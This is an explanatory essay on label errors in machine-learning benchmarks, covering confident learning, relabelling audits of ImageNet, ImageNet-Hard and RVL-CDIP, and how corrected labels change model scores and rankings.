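Relabelling everything is slow, so Northcutt and colleagues asked people to check only the labels that a model disputed. They found these labels using confident learning, a method Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang described in *Confident Learning* (2019). Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pictures, 600 labelled "wolf" and 400 labelled "husky".

The first step is to estimate the probability of each class for each picture, using a model that was not trained on that picture. Researchers can do this by dividing the pictures into parts and predicting each part with a model trained on the others. A model's predictions for its own training pictures are of little use, because it may have memorised the wrong labels. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, trained image models until they reproduced 99% to 100% of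 the wrong labels in their training data. Comparing labels with predictions then revealed at most 1% of the errors.

The second step sets a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability that the model gives the class on pictures with that label. If the average for "wolf" is 0.80, a picture labelled "husky" counts as a likely wolf only when the model gives "wolf" a probability of at least 0.80. Each class has its own threshold because the model tends to give higher probabilities to some classes than to others.

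The third step is a table of given labels against likely labels:

| Given label | Likely wolf | Likely husky | Reaches neither threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf (600 pictures) | 380 | 20 | 200 |
| Husky (400 pictures) | 30 | 270 | 100 |

Of the 400 "wolf" pictures that reached a threshold, 20 (5%) look like huskies. Applying that rate to all 600 "wolf" pictures gives an estimate of 30 wrong labels. For "husky", the rate is 30 in 300, or 10%, which gives an estimate of 40 wrong labels among all 400 pictures. The estimated total is 70.

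The program scores each picture by subtracting the probability of the other class from the probability of the given one, then flags the 70 with the lowest scores. A picture labelled "wolf" with probabilities of 0.10 for wolf and 0.90 for husky scores −0.80 and would be near the top of the list. People then check the 70 flagged pictures. If they confirm 36 as errors, the measured error rate is 3.6%, but this is a lower bound because nobody has checked the other 930.

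The calculation assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the item's true class. This allows for wolves being mislabelled as huskies more often than as teapots. But the method can miss errors that follow a pattern the model has learned.

### Error rates in ten test sets

Northcutt and colleagues applied the method to ten widely used datasets. As with 20 Newsgroups, a flagged item counted as an error if fewer than three of five crowd workers chose only the original label. For the two largest datasets, workers checked a random sample, and the researchers estimated the total number of errors from it.

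| Test set | Items | Labels flagged | Confirmed errors | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 10,000 | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 10,000 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 (the same with 100 classes) | 10,000 | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 (photographs) | 29,780 | 2,360 | 458 | 1.54% |
| ImageNet | 50,000 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 50.4 million | 6.8 million | 1,870 of 2,500 checked | 10.12% |
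| 20 Newsgroups | 7,532 | 93 | 82 | 1.09% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90% |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 10.0 million | 533,249 | 732 of 1,000 checked | 3.90% |
| AudioSet (sound clips) | 20,371 | 307 | 275 | 1.35% |

The average label error rate is 3.3%, but this includes labels that aren't clearly wrong. Of the 725 errors in IMDB, 552 are reviews on which the workers reached no majority. Most of these are probably mixed or unclear, with neither label plainly right. The workers agreed on the opposite label for only 173 reviews, or 0.7% of the test set.

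Experts examined 1,934 ImageNet pictures, some flagged and some not, to estimate how many errors the method had missed. They spent an average of 67 seconds on each label, compared with five seconds for the crowd workers. They found something wrong with 41% of the flagged pictures and 16% of the others. Since nine tenths of ImageNet's pictures were not flagged, the overall error rate would be close to 20%, more than three times the figure in the table.

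That 20% is higher than Volkov and colleagues' 12% partly because Northcutt and colleagues count a label as an error if the picture shows several objects and a second label fits equally well. Volkov and colleagues accept such labels. Without those cases, the experts' results imply an error rate of about 9%.

### What correction did to the rankings

Northcutt and colleagues then scored 34 pretrained ImageNet models before and after correcting the test labels. They relabeled 1,428 images for which most workers had agreed on the alternative label, and removed 1,488 that had no single agreed label. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and neither did the ranking of 13 models on CIFAR-10.

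On the 1,428 relabelled pictures alone, the models ranked very differently under the old and new labels. NASNet-large ranked first of 34 with the old labels but 29th with the new ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller model, went from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at learning patterns in label errors, or that developers had chosen designs that scored well on the old labels. Their experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

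The way the pictures were selected may also have contributed to the reversal. Candidates were chosen using a ResNet-50, and a picture entered the set only if workers preferred that model's suggestion to the old label. Models with similar predictions were therefore likely to do well against the new labels. A ResNet-50 in the comparison rose to second place, and ResNet-18 is a smaller version of the same design. The reversal is a warning that models can differ greatly on mislabelled items, but its size is unreliable.

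To find out how common such errors would have to be to change the overall ranking, Northcutt and colleagues gradually removed correctly labelled pictures from the test set and recalculated the scores. ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 once the relabelled pictures made up 9% of the test set, up from 2.9% at the start. This estimate assumes that additional errors would resemble those already found, which is doubtful for a dataset labelled by a different process.

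### Evidence that rankings survive

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from Recht and colleagues, who collected 10,000 new pictures from Flickr for the same 1,000 classes, limited them to roughly the same years as the originals, and repeated the crowd workers' task. When they tested more than 60 existing models on the new pictures without retraining, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the models' ranking barely changed. The first-place model dropped to third and the fourth-place model rose to first, but both scored 72.2% on the new pictures, so the swap is not meaningful. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one.

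The drop in accuracy had little to do with wrong labels. Correctly labeled pictures can still differ greatly in how easy they are to classify. Recht and colleagues built three versions of their test set from the same pool of pictures and removed the mislabeled ones they found by hand. In one version, an average of 73% of the crowd workers shown a picture had said it belonged to its class, and models scored 11.8 points lower than on the original test set. In another version, the average was 93%, and models scored 2.1 points higher than on the original.

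They also give a simple model of how scores can fall while the order holds. Each classifier has a skill s and each picture has a difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer rises with the difference between them. If difficulty follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, accuracy is

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 1 and μ = 0, classifiers with skills of 1.5 and 1.0 score 86% and 76%. If the pictures become harder and μ rises to 0.5, they score 76% and 64%. The order can't change because each classifier has only one skill. The formula leaves out the case that matters most for label errors, in which one classifier is better on correctly labelled pictures and another on mislabelled ones.

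The experiment also kept the source, the classes and the labelling procedure the same, so models could benefit from ImageNet's labelling habits on both test sets. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) cites an independent relabelling that found 11.9% of the new test set's labels were wrong, about the same share as in ImageNet.

Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, removed these similarities. They chose 1,000 classes not in ImageNet, such as "cleats" and "batter", and took 1,000 pictures for each from a huge collection of captioned web images. A program selected pictures whose captions were close in meaning to the dictionary definition of the class, and nobody checked the result. They then trained nine model designs, ranging from AlexNet (2012) to recent ones, from scratch on this data, with the same limits on tuning for each.

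The best design reached about 60% accuracy on ImageNot, compared with 85% on ImageNet, but all nine designs ranked in the same order on both. Their improvements over AlexNet also matched closely, with a correlation of 0.99. Salaudeen and Hardt conclude that researchers may not need clean labels to measure progress. These results are strong evidence that the history of model design did not depend on ImageNet's particular mistakes.

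The ImageNot experiment is weaker evidence that label errors are harmless. Nobody corrected ImageNot's labels, so both rankings in the comparison are based on imperfect labels, and there is no ranking based on correct labels to check them against. If newer designs are better at learning label errors of any kind, they will lead on both datasets partly for that reason. The nine designs also spanned 28 points on ImageNet, which makes the broad order easier to reproduce. A few pairs, such as ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161, scored so closely that chance differences in training could change their order. Earlier work by Kornblith and colleagues found that rankings carried over less closely to smaller datasets. Salaudeen and Hardt limit their claim to comparing designs and do not extend it to scores as measures of what a model can do.

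Dataset builders often pay several people to label each item and take the majority vote. In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove that with noisy labels and a fixed budget, the best way to find the better of two classifiers on a two-class task is to collect one label each for more items.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose annotators are right 80% of the time, the two classifiers disagree on 10% of items, one classifier is two percentage points more accurate, and the budget pays for 3,000 labels.

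| | 3,000 items, one label each | 1,000 items, three labels each |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that are correct | 80% | 89.6% (by majority) |
| Expected lead of the better classifier | 1.2 points | 1.6 points |
| Typical random variation in that lead | 0.6 points | 1.0 points |
| Chance that the better classifier comes out ahead | 98% | 94% |

The cleaner labels give a larger expected lead, but the larger sample more than offsets that advantage. This calculation assumes that annotators err independently of one another and of the classifiers, and that extra unlabeled items are free. If all annotators make the same mistake about school buses, and one classifier has learned that mistake, neither more items nor more labels per item will help.

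### When a benchmark keeps the pictures that models get wrong

As scores on a benchmark approach the maximum, researchers often build a harder one from the items that models still get wrong. Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) did this in *ImageNet-Hard* to test the robustness of image classifiers. They collected pictures from several ImageNet-style datasets and kept each picture that CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, misclassified in all 324 zoomed and cropped versions.

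A filter that keeps the pictures models get wrong also collects label errors, because a model appears to fail when the label is wrong. Guo measured this effect on ImageNet's validation set, using Volkov and colleagues' labels. ImageNet's label was wrong for 11.1% of all pictures, but for 61% of the pictures that all 66 classifiers got wrong. These figures imply that the filter kept about a fifth of the mislabelled pictures and fewer than 2% of the others. About half of ImageNet-Hard comes from ImageNet itself, and for 32% of those pictures none of the accepted answers is correct.

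Guo then examined how corrected labels affect a measure called effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy on the new benchmark − accuracy expected from the model's ImageNet score

The expected accuracy comes from a line fitted to the scores of 67 ordinary supervised classifiers. If supervised classifiers that score 75% on ImageNet typically score 30% on the new benchmark, a model that scores 75% on ImageNet and 26.3% on the new benchmark has an effective robustness of −3.7 points. Negative values suggest that a model performs worse on unusual pictures than its ImageNet score predicts.

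On ImageNet-Hard, 22 zero-shot models trained on pictures and text averaged −3.7 points of robustness relative to supervised classifiers of similar accuracy when scored with the original labels, and +2.1 when scored with corrected ones. Correcting the labels therefore reversed the conclusion about which group was more robust.

There is good evidence that the mean rose, but not that it ended up positive or negative overall. On the half with human corrections, it rose from −12.5 to −8.4, which is still negative. On the other half it rose from +6.5 to +14.7, but two language models made those corrections by choosing among candidate classes, some of which an image-text model had proposed. The scoring was also lenient because it accepted both the original and the corrected answers.

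Guo also calculated the expected accuracy from ImageNet's uncorrected labels. Volkov and colleagues found that correcting those labels raises the scores of three image-text models by 2.3 to 3.0 points and those of supervised models by at most 1.2. If Guo had corrected both benchmarks, the expected accuracy of the zero-shot models would probably have been higher, and the mean of +2.1 could have been smaller or even negative.

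Correcting the labels in ImageNet-Hard changed model rankings much less than scores. The best of 103 models scored 55.5%, up from 42.2%, but no model in the top ten moved by more than one place. Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair, was 0.90, so about 95% of pairs kept their order. A claim about which model is best can therefore still hold after correction even when a claim about robustness based on the same scores does not.

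### When a ranking should hold

A ranking should hold if label errors affect all models alike. We can check this with Volkov and colleagues' results, which separate pictures whose original label was right from those whose label was wrong. The table shows four of their models, SigLIP2, which is an image-text model, and three that they group as supervised. The last two columns give accuracy against the new labels for pictures with a single class only.

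| Model | All pictures, old labels | All pictures, new labels | Old label was right | Old label was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 96.9% | 35.6% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 87.1% | 88.2% | 93.8% | 36.7% |
| DINOv3 | 86.5% | 87.7% | 94.1% | 35.9% |
| SigLIP2 | 85.8% | 88.4% | 93.6% | 43.0% |

Under the new scoring, EVA-02 stays first by a wide margin, but SigLIP2 overtakes both DINOv3 and EfficientNetV2. SigLIP2 scores seven points higher than DINOv3 on images whose old label was wrong and slightly lower on images whose old label was right. Most of its overall lead over DINOv3 comes from images with several classes, where the new scoring accepts any of them. Models trained on ImageNet's labels could have learned which object the label usually names, which helps them less under the new scoring. The annotators also saw suggestions from an image-text model, which may have slightly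 favoured SigLIP2.

How many wrong labels it takes to reverse a ranking depends on these differences. Suppose model A leads by r points on correctly labelled items, model B leads by w points on mislabelled ones when both are scored against the correct answers, and a share e of the labels is wrong. Model B is the better one overall if

e > r / (r + w).

For DINOv3 and SigLIP2 on single-class pictures, r is 0.5 and w is 7.1, so SigLIP2 is better if more than about 7% of the labels are wrong. The actual share is 8.8%. For EVA-02 and SigLIP2, r is 3.4 and w is 7.4, so about 31% of the labels would have to be wrong for SigLIP2 to be better.

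ImageNet's rankings are therefore fairly reliable for models that are several points apart or that learned from the same labels in similar ways. They are unreliable for models a point apart when only one has learned the patterns in ImageNet's labelling, as often happens when researchers compare a fine-tuned model with a zero-shot one. Label mismatch can be far more common in other datasets. Cech and colleagues judged 74 of 100 posts in alt.atheism to be off topic. At that rate, one model's seven-point lead on the off-topic posts would outweigh another's lead of almost 20 points on the rest.

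## RVL-CDIP: archive filing tags used as document types

RVL-CDIP, the standard benchmark for classifying scanned documents, consists of 400,000 page images in 16 classes of about 25,000 each, including "letter", "memo", "invoice" and "budget". It came without definitions of these classes, whereas the crowd workers who checked ImageNet's pictures saw a definition of each class. The pages, most of them first pages, come from documents that became public through lawsuits against American tobacco companies. Researchers train models on 320,000 of the images, tune them on 40,000 and test them on the remaining 40,000.

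Harley, Ufkes and Derpanis (2015) introduced the dataset in *Evaluation of Deep Convolutional Nets for Document Image Classification and Retrieval*. They drew the pages at random from an archive of about seven million documents and based each page's label on its existing tags. They warned that many documents had missing or wrong tags. Many pages also had tags for more than one of the new classes, but each page kept only one label. They were mainly interested in how pages look, and one of their examples is a letter and a memo that differ only in the address section.

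Nobody documented who assigned the tags. Larson and Leach (2026), whose *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* is the most thorough audit of the dataset, think staff at the library that hosted the archive probably did. Tags meant to make documents searchable don't need to be mutually exclusive, but the 16 classes of a classification benchmark do.

Larson and Leach surveyed 34 papers that report results on RVL-CDIP and found that 23 of them use no other dataset to test document classification. The best reported accuracy has risen from about 90% for early neural networks to 98.8% for LayoutLLM in 2024.

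### Definitions written to fit the labels

Larson and Leach had to decide what each class meant before they could count wrong labels, so they read 1,000 training pages from each class and described what they found. Most classes mixed several kinds of document. "Resume" covers CVs, business cards and short biographies of executives, and "advertisement" includes scripts for radio and television spots.

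Images of bank cheques appeared under both "budget" and "invoice", although a cheque is neither in the ordinary sense. Larson and Leach assigned cheques to "budget" in their written rule because cheques made up 8.8% of the budget pages they reviewed and 3.8% of the invoice pages. They drew several other boundaries between labels in the same way.

This is circular, because the rule for deciding whether a label is right comes from the labels. If those proportions held for all 25,000 pages in each class, there would be about 2,200 cheques under "budget" and 950 under "invoice". The chosen rule assigns cheques to "budget", which makes 950 labels wrong. Assigning them to "invoice" would have made 2,200 wrong, and assigning them to neither class would have made all 3,150 wrong. Following the majority therefore minimises the number of label errors. It also hides any label mismatch that the archive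 applied consistently. Under the written rules, a request for a political campaign contribution is a correct "budget" page, although few people would expect to find one there.

Larson and Leach did overrule the archive when a kind of page had no connection with its class. The phrase "image not available" appears in the text of 494 pages, 375 of which are labeled "advertisement". These pages are mostly placeholders for documents held elsewhere, and Larson and Leach decided that such pages fit no class. The test set contains 54 of them, including 11 with labels other than "advertisement". All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach had trained on the original labels classified all 54 as advertisements.

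### A review of every page

Seven undergraduate volunteers spent about two years checking all 400,000 pages. Each batch held 1,000 pages from one class, and the volunteers answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to whether each page fit the written definition of that class. The project lead rechecked every "no" and "unsure" and a sample of the "yes" answers, and the team revised the definitions when new borderline cases came up. Under the final definitions, 10.5% of the labels are wrong. The table gives the rates for eight of the classes.

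| Class | Page fits no class | Page fits a different class | Page fits its own class and another | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 15.32% | 15.51% | 0.42% | 31.26% |
| Budget | 4.93% | 8.48% | 3.94% | 17.35% |
| Invoice | 5.83% | 8.52% | 0.60% | 14.94% |
| Form | 4.54% | 3.60% | 6.10% | 14.25% |
| Handwritten | 9.50% | 2.12% | 1.03% | 12.66% |
| Email | 8.12% | 1.27% | 0.12% | 9.51% |
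| Memo | 3.11% | 1.72% | 1.12% | 5.96% |
| Resume | 1.47% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 1.48% |
| All 16 classes | 5.17% | 3.84% | 1.49% | 10.51% |

Larson and Leach call these three kinds of error "unknown", "wrong" and "mixed". The reviewers remained unsure about another 0.98% of pages.

The reviewers moved 3,878 letters to another class, 3,253 of them to memos, although the boundary between letters and memos is often unclear, according to the written definitions. If those 3,253 pages counted as letters, the error rate for the letter class would fall from 31% to 18%, but the overall rate would fall only from 10.5% to 9.7%, so the overall rate depends little on that boundary. About half of the errors in the letter class are pages that fit none of the 16 classes.

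With this many errors, a score for a single class is hard to interpret. Suppose a model assigns 950 of 1,000 pages labelled "letter" to that class. At the rates in the table, about 308 of the 1,000 are not letters. Even if all 50 pages the model rejected are among them, at least 258 of the 950 pages counted as correct, or 27%, are not letters.

Larson and Leach measured agreement among reviewers on a sample of 1,500 pages from five classes and found a Fleiss's kappa of 0.74. The sample included letters and memos but no budgets, invoices or forms, so agreement on these other difficult classes is unknown. The procedure also made it easy to accept a label, since reviewers knew each page's current label and the project lead rechecked only some of the acceptances. Larson and Leach therefore think their error rate is more likely to be too low than too high.

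Other estimates are similar. *On Evaluation of Document Classification with RVL-CDIP* (Larson, Lim and Leach) had estimated from a sample that 8.1% of labels were wrong. The comparable rate for the training pages in the full review is 9.0%. *Revising RVL-CDIP* (Larson, Nagy and colleagues, 2026) gives 12%, close to the full review's 11.5% if "unsure" pages count as errors. These teams overlap, so the figures are not independent.

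Counts of pages with several valid labels vary much more. In *Label Errors in the Tobacco3482 Dataset*, Lim, Larson and Leach (2024) inspected every page of a smaller dataset from the same archive. They found that 11.7% of pages had the wrong label or fitted no class, and 16.7% had more than one valid label, compared with 1.49% in RVL-CDIP. Differences in the reviewers' rules may explain much of this gap. For example, the RVL-CDIP reviewers followed that dataset's convention of labelling a handwritten letter only as "handwritten", so they didn't count such pages as having two valid labels.

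### Why confident learning missed most of the errors

Larson and Leach tested whether software could find the label errors that reviewers had spent two years finding by reading. They used confident learning, which flags an item when a model trained on the dataset's own labels confidently predicts another class. They applied it to the predictions of eleven models on the 40,000 test pages, where the reviewers had found 4,719 labels (11.8%) to be wrong or doubtful.

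Depending on the model, the method estimated that between 2.0% and 6.0% of the labels were wrong, and it found only 10.5% to 22.8% of the bad labels the reviewers found. It found the fewest with LayoutLMv3, which combines the page image with the words and their positions and was the most accurate of the eleven models on the benchmark. In the "letter" class, 30.7% of the test labels were wrong or doubtful, but the method flagged only 5.6% of the pages on average.

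The method fails because the models have learned the errors. Memos are labeled "letter" in the training pages as well as the test pages, so a model predicts "letter" for a similar memo and the method has no disagreement to flag. Changing the confidence threshold would not solve this, because even flagging every page where the model's answer differed from the label missed more than 60% of the bad labels. The method also found errors with a known correction about as rarely as other errors, so the many pages that fit no class do not explain the failure.

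### What a score of 98.8% implies

LayoutLLM's answers match 98.8% of the test labels. According to the full review, 9.0% of the dataset's labels are wrong, meaning that the page fits a different class or none. This figure excludes pages with several valid labels, because the original label is one of them. If the test set has the same error rate, LayoutLLM's answers match a wrong label on at least 7.8% of test pages, since they differ from the labels on only 1.2%.

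Larson and Leach also give separate counts for the test set, which make the calculation more exact. In the test set, 2,511 pages fit no class and 1,166 fit a different class from their label, so 3,677 labels are wrong. The model's predictions differ from 480 labels, so they match at least 3,197 (87%) of the wrong ones. The accuracy bounds given earlier imply that the model identifies the document type correctly on between 89.6% and 92.0% of the test pages.

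Most of the gap between those figures and 98.8% comes from the 2,511 pages on which every possible answer is wrong. Without those pages, the model's accuracy is between 95.6% and 98.2%. LayoutLLM may therefore be very good at recognising document types, but that skill alone could not produce a score of 98.8%. The model must also reproduce some of the archive's filing practices or rely on memorised pages.

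Larson and Leach could not check LayoutLLM because no trained version is public, but they tested LayoutLMv3 on the 1,166 pages with a corrected label. LayoutLMv3 gave the old label for 75.8% of these pages and the corrected one for 15.7%. A simple linear classifier that uses only word frequencies gave the old label for 56.8% and the corrected one for 34.6%.

Correcting the test labels therefore affected models differently. LayoutLMv3 fell from 94.8% to 94.6%, and Donut, a model that reads text directly from the page image, fell from 95.2% to 94.9%. Of the models Larson and Leach tested, these two were the most accurate on the original labels and the only ones whose scores fell. A linear classifier that combines word frequencies with image features rose from 93.1% to 94.8%, narrowly overtaking LayoutLMv3. As with ImageNet, the ranking of models that score within a point or two of each other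 depends on which labels are treated as correct.

Other differences between experiments can be larger than the gaps on the leaderboard. RVL-CDIP contains only images, so most models that use text need separate software to extract it, which researchers choose themselves. When Larson and Leach trained the same model designs on text from two such programs, accuracy differed by 4.1 to 8.3 points, while successive versions of LayoutLM differ by less than one point.

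### Identification codes and duplicate pages

Parties to a lawsuit stamp a serial number, often called a Bates number, on the pages they hand over. Larson and Leach found one on 92% of 11,200 sampled RVL-CDIP pages. Pages with neighbouring numbers tend to belong to the same class, perhaps because the companies kept documents of the same kind together. The format and position of the numbers also differ between classes. In the sample, 99.9% of the numbers on "handwritten" pages begin with the digit 5.

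Larson and Leach tested how well the codes predict the labels by training a classifier that received no other information about the page. Its inputs included the code's position, size and first characters, and the classes of the training pages with the nearest numbers. It matched 69.2% of the test labels, compared with about 6% for random guessing. Using only the count, position and size of the codes on a page gave 42.0%. The archive's file names, which contain the same numbers, gave 68.8% without any image. Part of this accuracy comes from near-duplicate pages across the training and test sets, but the codes are clearly a powerful shortcut.

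Larson and Leach erased the codes from the test pages to check whether models trained on whole pages relied on them. Seven image models lost 3.1 to 4.8 points, LayoutLMv3 lost 2.1 and Donut lost 11.0. Four zero-shot image-text models, which had never trained on RVL-CDIP, improved by 0.3 to 1.8 points. Because erasing the codes had not made the pages harder to classify in general, the trained models must have been relying on them.

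The loss was especially large on the 3,553 test pages that fitted no class, fitted several or left the reviewers unsure. The image models lost 11.6 to 18.3 points on these pages, compared with 2.2 to 3.6 on the rest. Larson and Leach conclude that models use the codes mostly to reproduce labels that a page's content does not support.

"Mostly" is probably too strong. Those 3,553 pages are fewer than a tenth of the test set and account for only about a third of the matches that the image models lost. For four models that read text, the share is between a third and a half. These shares may be too low, because the other pages include the 1,166 with corrected labels, for which there is no separate figure. It is safer to conclude that a model is several times as likely to depend on the code when the content does not support the label. Training on corrected labels greatly reduced this dependence.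 Image models trained that way lost only 0.5 to 1.5 points without the codes, and LayoutLMv3 lost 0.1.

A model can also match a label without recognising the document type if it saw a copy of the page in training. At least 35.2% of the test pages have a copy or near-copy in the training set, counting forms that share a printed template but have different entries. In the "specification" class, the figure is 82.2%. Trained models scored 1.8 to 4.2 points lower on test pages without a detected copy. Zero-shot image models did about as well on these pages as on the full test set, so harder pages alone do not explain the drop. Models may also repeat label errors from memory, since 48% of the test pages with a corrected label have a copy in the training set, and that copy may have the same wrong label.

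### Training on corrected labels

Larson and Leach retrained 13 models after correcting the labels or removing the pages that had no single correct label. They tested the models on the corrected test set and on 1,002 new pages from other sources. The table gives accuracy for five of these models and for two that they did not retrain.

| Model | Test part, original labels | Test part, corrected labels | New pages, original training | New pages, corrected training |
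|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayoutLMv3 | 94.8% | 97.5% | 83.7% | 97.2% |
| LayoutLM (text and positions) | 93.4% | 96.7% | 91.0% | 96.7% |
| Linear classifier, words and image features | 93.1% | 97.1% | 89.8% | 97.3% |
| DiT (image only) | 92.8% | 95.9% | 71.2% | 86.9% |
| Linear classifier, words only | 88.9% | 93.4% | 84.6% | 85.7% |
| Donut (not retrained) | 95.2% | 94.9% | 78.9% | – |
| SigLIP 2 (zero-shot) | 54.0% | 58.7% | 93.1% | – |

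The original test scores were slightly too low for the 13 retrained models. With corrected labels, no codes and no duplicated test pages, these models scored 0.9 to 2.9 points higher than under the original conditions, and LayoutLMv3 reached 96.5%. Correcting the labels raised scores more than removing the codes and duplicates lowered them. But this comparison covers only 23,132 of the 40,000 test pages and excludes those that were hardest to label.

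The seven image models that Larson and Leach had trained on the original labels scored 22 to 28 points lower on the new pages than on the test set, and Donut scored 16 points lower. Larson, Lim and colleagues first released the new pages in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Performance on Document Image Classifiers*. They took them from general web searches and from DocumentCloud, an online repository that includes government and legal documents released under freedom-of-information laws. Most of the pages are more recent than anything in RVL-CDIP, many were created on a computer rather than scanned, and none has an identification code.

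Training on corrected labels recovered much of that loss. The seven image models gained 10.0 to 15.7 points on the new pages, several times their gain on the test set. In *Revising RVL-CDIP*, Larson, Nagy and colleagues report an average gain of 8.1 points on the same pages for the models they retrained. These gains are direct evidence that wrong training labels can reduce accuracy more than results on the benchmark's own test set show.

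Almost all of LayoutLMv3's 13-point gain comes from one class, the 176 handwritten pages in the new collection. Three copies of the model trained on the original labels classified between 16% and 31% of these pages correctly, while copies trained on corrected labels averaged 93%. If every class counted equally, the model's accuracy would have risen about seven points, from 90.0% to 97.2%, so the size of the gain depends heavily on how many handwritten pages the collection contains.

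The reviewers' corrections suggest why handwriting was such a problem. They moved about 1,800 pages into "handwritten" from other classes, including 449 from "scientific report" and 272 from "letter". The archive had apparently tagged those pages by their content. LayoutLMv3 tended to put the new handwritten pages into the same classes, as well as "memo" and "presentation". Training the model without identification codes but with the original labels raised its accuracy on the new pages by only two points, so the codes were probably not the main cause.

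### How the new pages were chosen

SigLIP 2, a zero-shot model that compares a page image with the class names, matched only 54.0% of the original test labels. On the new pages, it reached 93.1%, better than any model trained on the original labels. Someone who relied on the benchmark to choose a model for present-day documents would have rejected SigLIP 2.

Wrong test labels explain little of the difference between those two scores. Correcting them raised SigLIP 2's score to 58.7%, and removing the codes and duplicated pages as well raised it to 60.5%. That leaves a gap of almost 33 points, much of which may come from how the researchers chose the new pages. They accepted only unambiguous examples of each class, so the new pages test the clearest cases of each concept and would not include a cheque labelled "budget". They also left out the classes "advertisement", "file folder", "presentation"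 and "scientific report" because they could not find enough recent examples. A web search for "invoice" also tends to return pages that match the name, which favours a model that classifies by name.

The same choices limit what the retraining results show. One research group wrote the definitions and used them both to correct the training labels and to label the new pages. Models trained on the corrected labels could therefore do better on the new pages partly because they had learned that group's view of each class. SigLIP 2 never saw the definitions or the corrected labels, yet its predictions matched the group's labels on 93.1% of the new pages, so those labels must be close to the ordinary meanings of the class names. This comparison does not cover ambiguous pages or the four missing classes.

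High accuracy on the new pages also does not show that a model can recognise a page that fits no class. RVL-CDIP gives every page one of its 16 labels, including the 5% that reviewers said fitted none. Larson and Leach tested models on 2,915 documents that fitted no class, such as sheet music, schedules and court filings. For each of 13 models trained on the original labels, they set a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the 1,002 new pages. At that threshold, even the best model accepted 59.5% of the documents that fitted no class. Retraining on corrected labels made models more confident on both kinds of page. Most of the retrained models separated the two somewhat better, but only because their confidence rose more on the pages that fitted a class.

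### Names, corpus-based definitions and dictionary definitions

A zero-shot language model could in principle do better on RVL-CDIP if the prompt explained what each class contains. Larson and Leach tried three prompts on four open-weight language models, giving them the text extracted from each page. The first prompt listed only the class names. The second added definitions based on the dataset, where "budget" includes, for example, cheques and requests for campaign contributions. The third used dictionary-style definitions, where a budget is an estimate of expected income and expense.

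This experiment kept the class names unchanged and tested whether the definitions added any information beyond the names. Halterman and Keith had shuffled the names to test whether models follow definitions at all. The table gives accuracy on the original test labels and on the new pages.

| Model and pages | Names only | Definitions based on the dataset | Dictionary definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
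| Llama 4 Maverick, test part | 67.6% | 73.8% | 67.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b, test part | 64.6% | 70.6% | 64.8% |
| Qwen 3 32B, test part | 62.3% | 63.6% | 58.6% |
| Mistral 7B, test part | 57.0% | 54.6% | 55.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, new pages | 87.8% | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b, new pages | 84.3% | 83.2% | 82.3% |
| Qwen 3 32B, new pages | 85.4% | 81.6% | 81.8% |
| Mistral 7B, new pages | 78.2% | 76.4% | 68.3% |

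On the test split, definitions based on the dataset raised the scores of Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-20b by about six points, removing 19% and 17% of their errors respectively. Dictionary definitions made almost no difference to either model, so the gain did not come from the longer prompt. On the new pages, the dataset-based definitions had no statistically significant effect on these two models and made Qwen 3 32B worse. Larson and Leach interpret the gain as a measure of how much of the RVL-CDIP task consists of the archive's own conventions.

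That interpretation is reasonable, but six points is only a rough measure. Mistral 7B did worse with the dataset-based definitions, and Qwen 3 32B gained only 1.3 points, so the result depends on how well a model can use a long list of definitions. The prompt also differs from the final written definitions in at least one place, putting price quotations and estimates under "invoice" instead of "budget". The definitions could also help less on the new pages, because the researchers had already excluded the ambiguous pages for which a definition would be most useful.

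The low scores on the test part are also partly due to the input the models were given. Extracted text rarely shows that a page is handwritten. Measured against the corrected labels, another zero-shot model, Jev, recognised 3% of the handwritten test pages from their text and 49% from their images. The gap between a text-only language model at 68% and LayoutLMv3 at 95% therefore reflects differences in input as well as in knowledge of the archive.

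On the corrected test labels, Llama 4 Maverick scored 72.8% with names alone and 79.9% with the dataset-based definitions, a slightly larger gain than on the original labels. The corrected labels still count a cheque as a "budget", which a model cannot predict from the ordinary meaning of the word.

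## Word senses: the same answers scored against corrected labels

Word sense disambiguation is the task of deciding which of a word's dictionary senses fits a particular sentence. It is text classification with a separate set of labels for each word. The labels usually come from WordNet, which also supplied ImageNet's class names. Each label has a written definition, but the definitions do not always make clear which label is correct. For example, one sentence in a training collection suggests restricting any new employee benefits to those funded by profit-sharing. WordNet's senses of "restrict" include "place restrictions on; curtail" and "place limits on (extent or access)". The original annotator chose the first and the language model GPT-5.5 chose the second, and few readers could confidently say which is right.

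Most results for English are based on 7,253 test items that Raganato and colleagues assembled in 2017 from five earlier competitions. In 2022, Maru and colleagues corrected many of the labels and cut the set to 4,917 items, partly by dropping words with only one sense. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) corrected the labels again, named the result lexEN, and graded each system's stored answers against all three sets of labels. The answers stay the same, so any change in a score must come from the labels.

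### How 363 labels came under review

Having experts check every item would have cost too much, so Philippov and colleagues used models to choose which items the experts would check. They ran eight variants of GPT-5.5 and flagged an item if at least six of them disagreed with its label. This flagged 363 items, and a threshold of five would have added 59.

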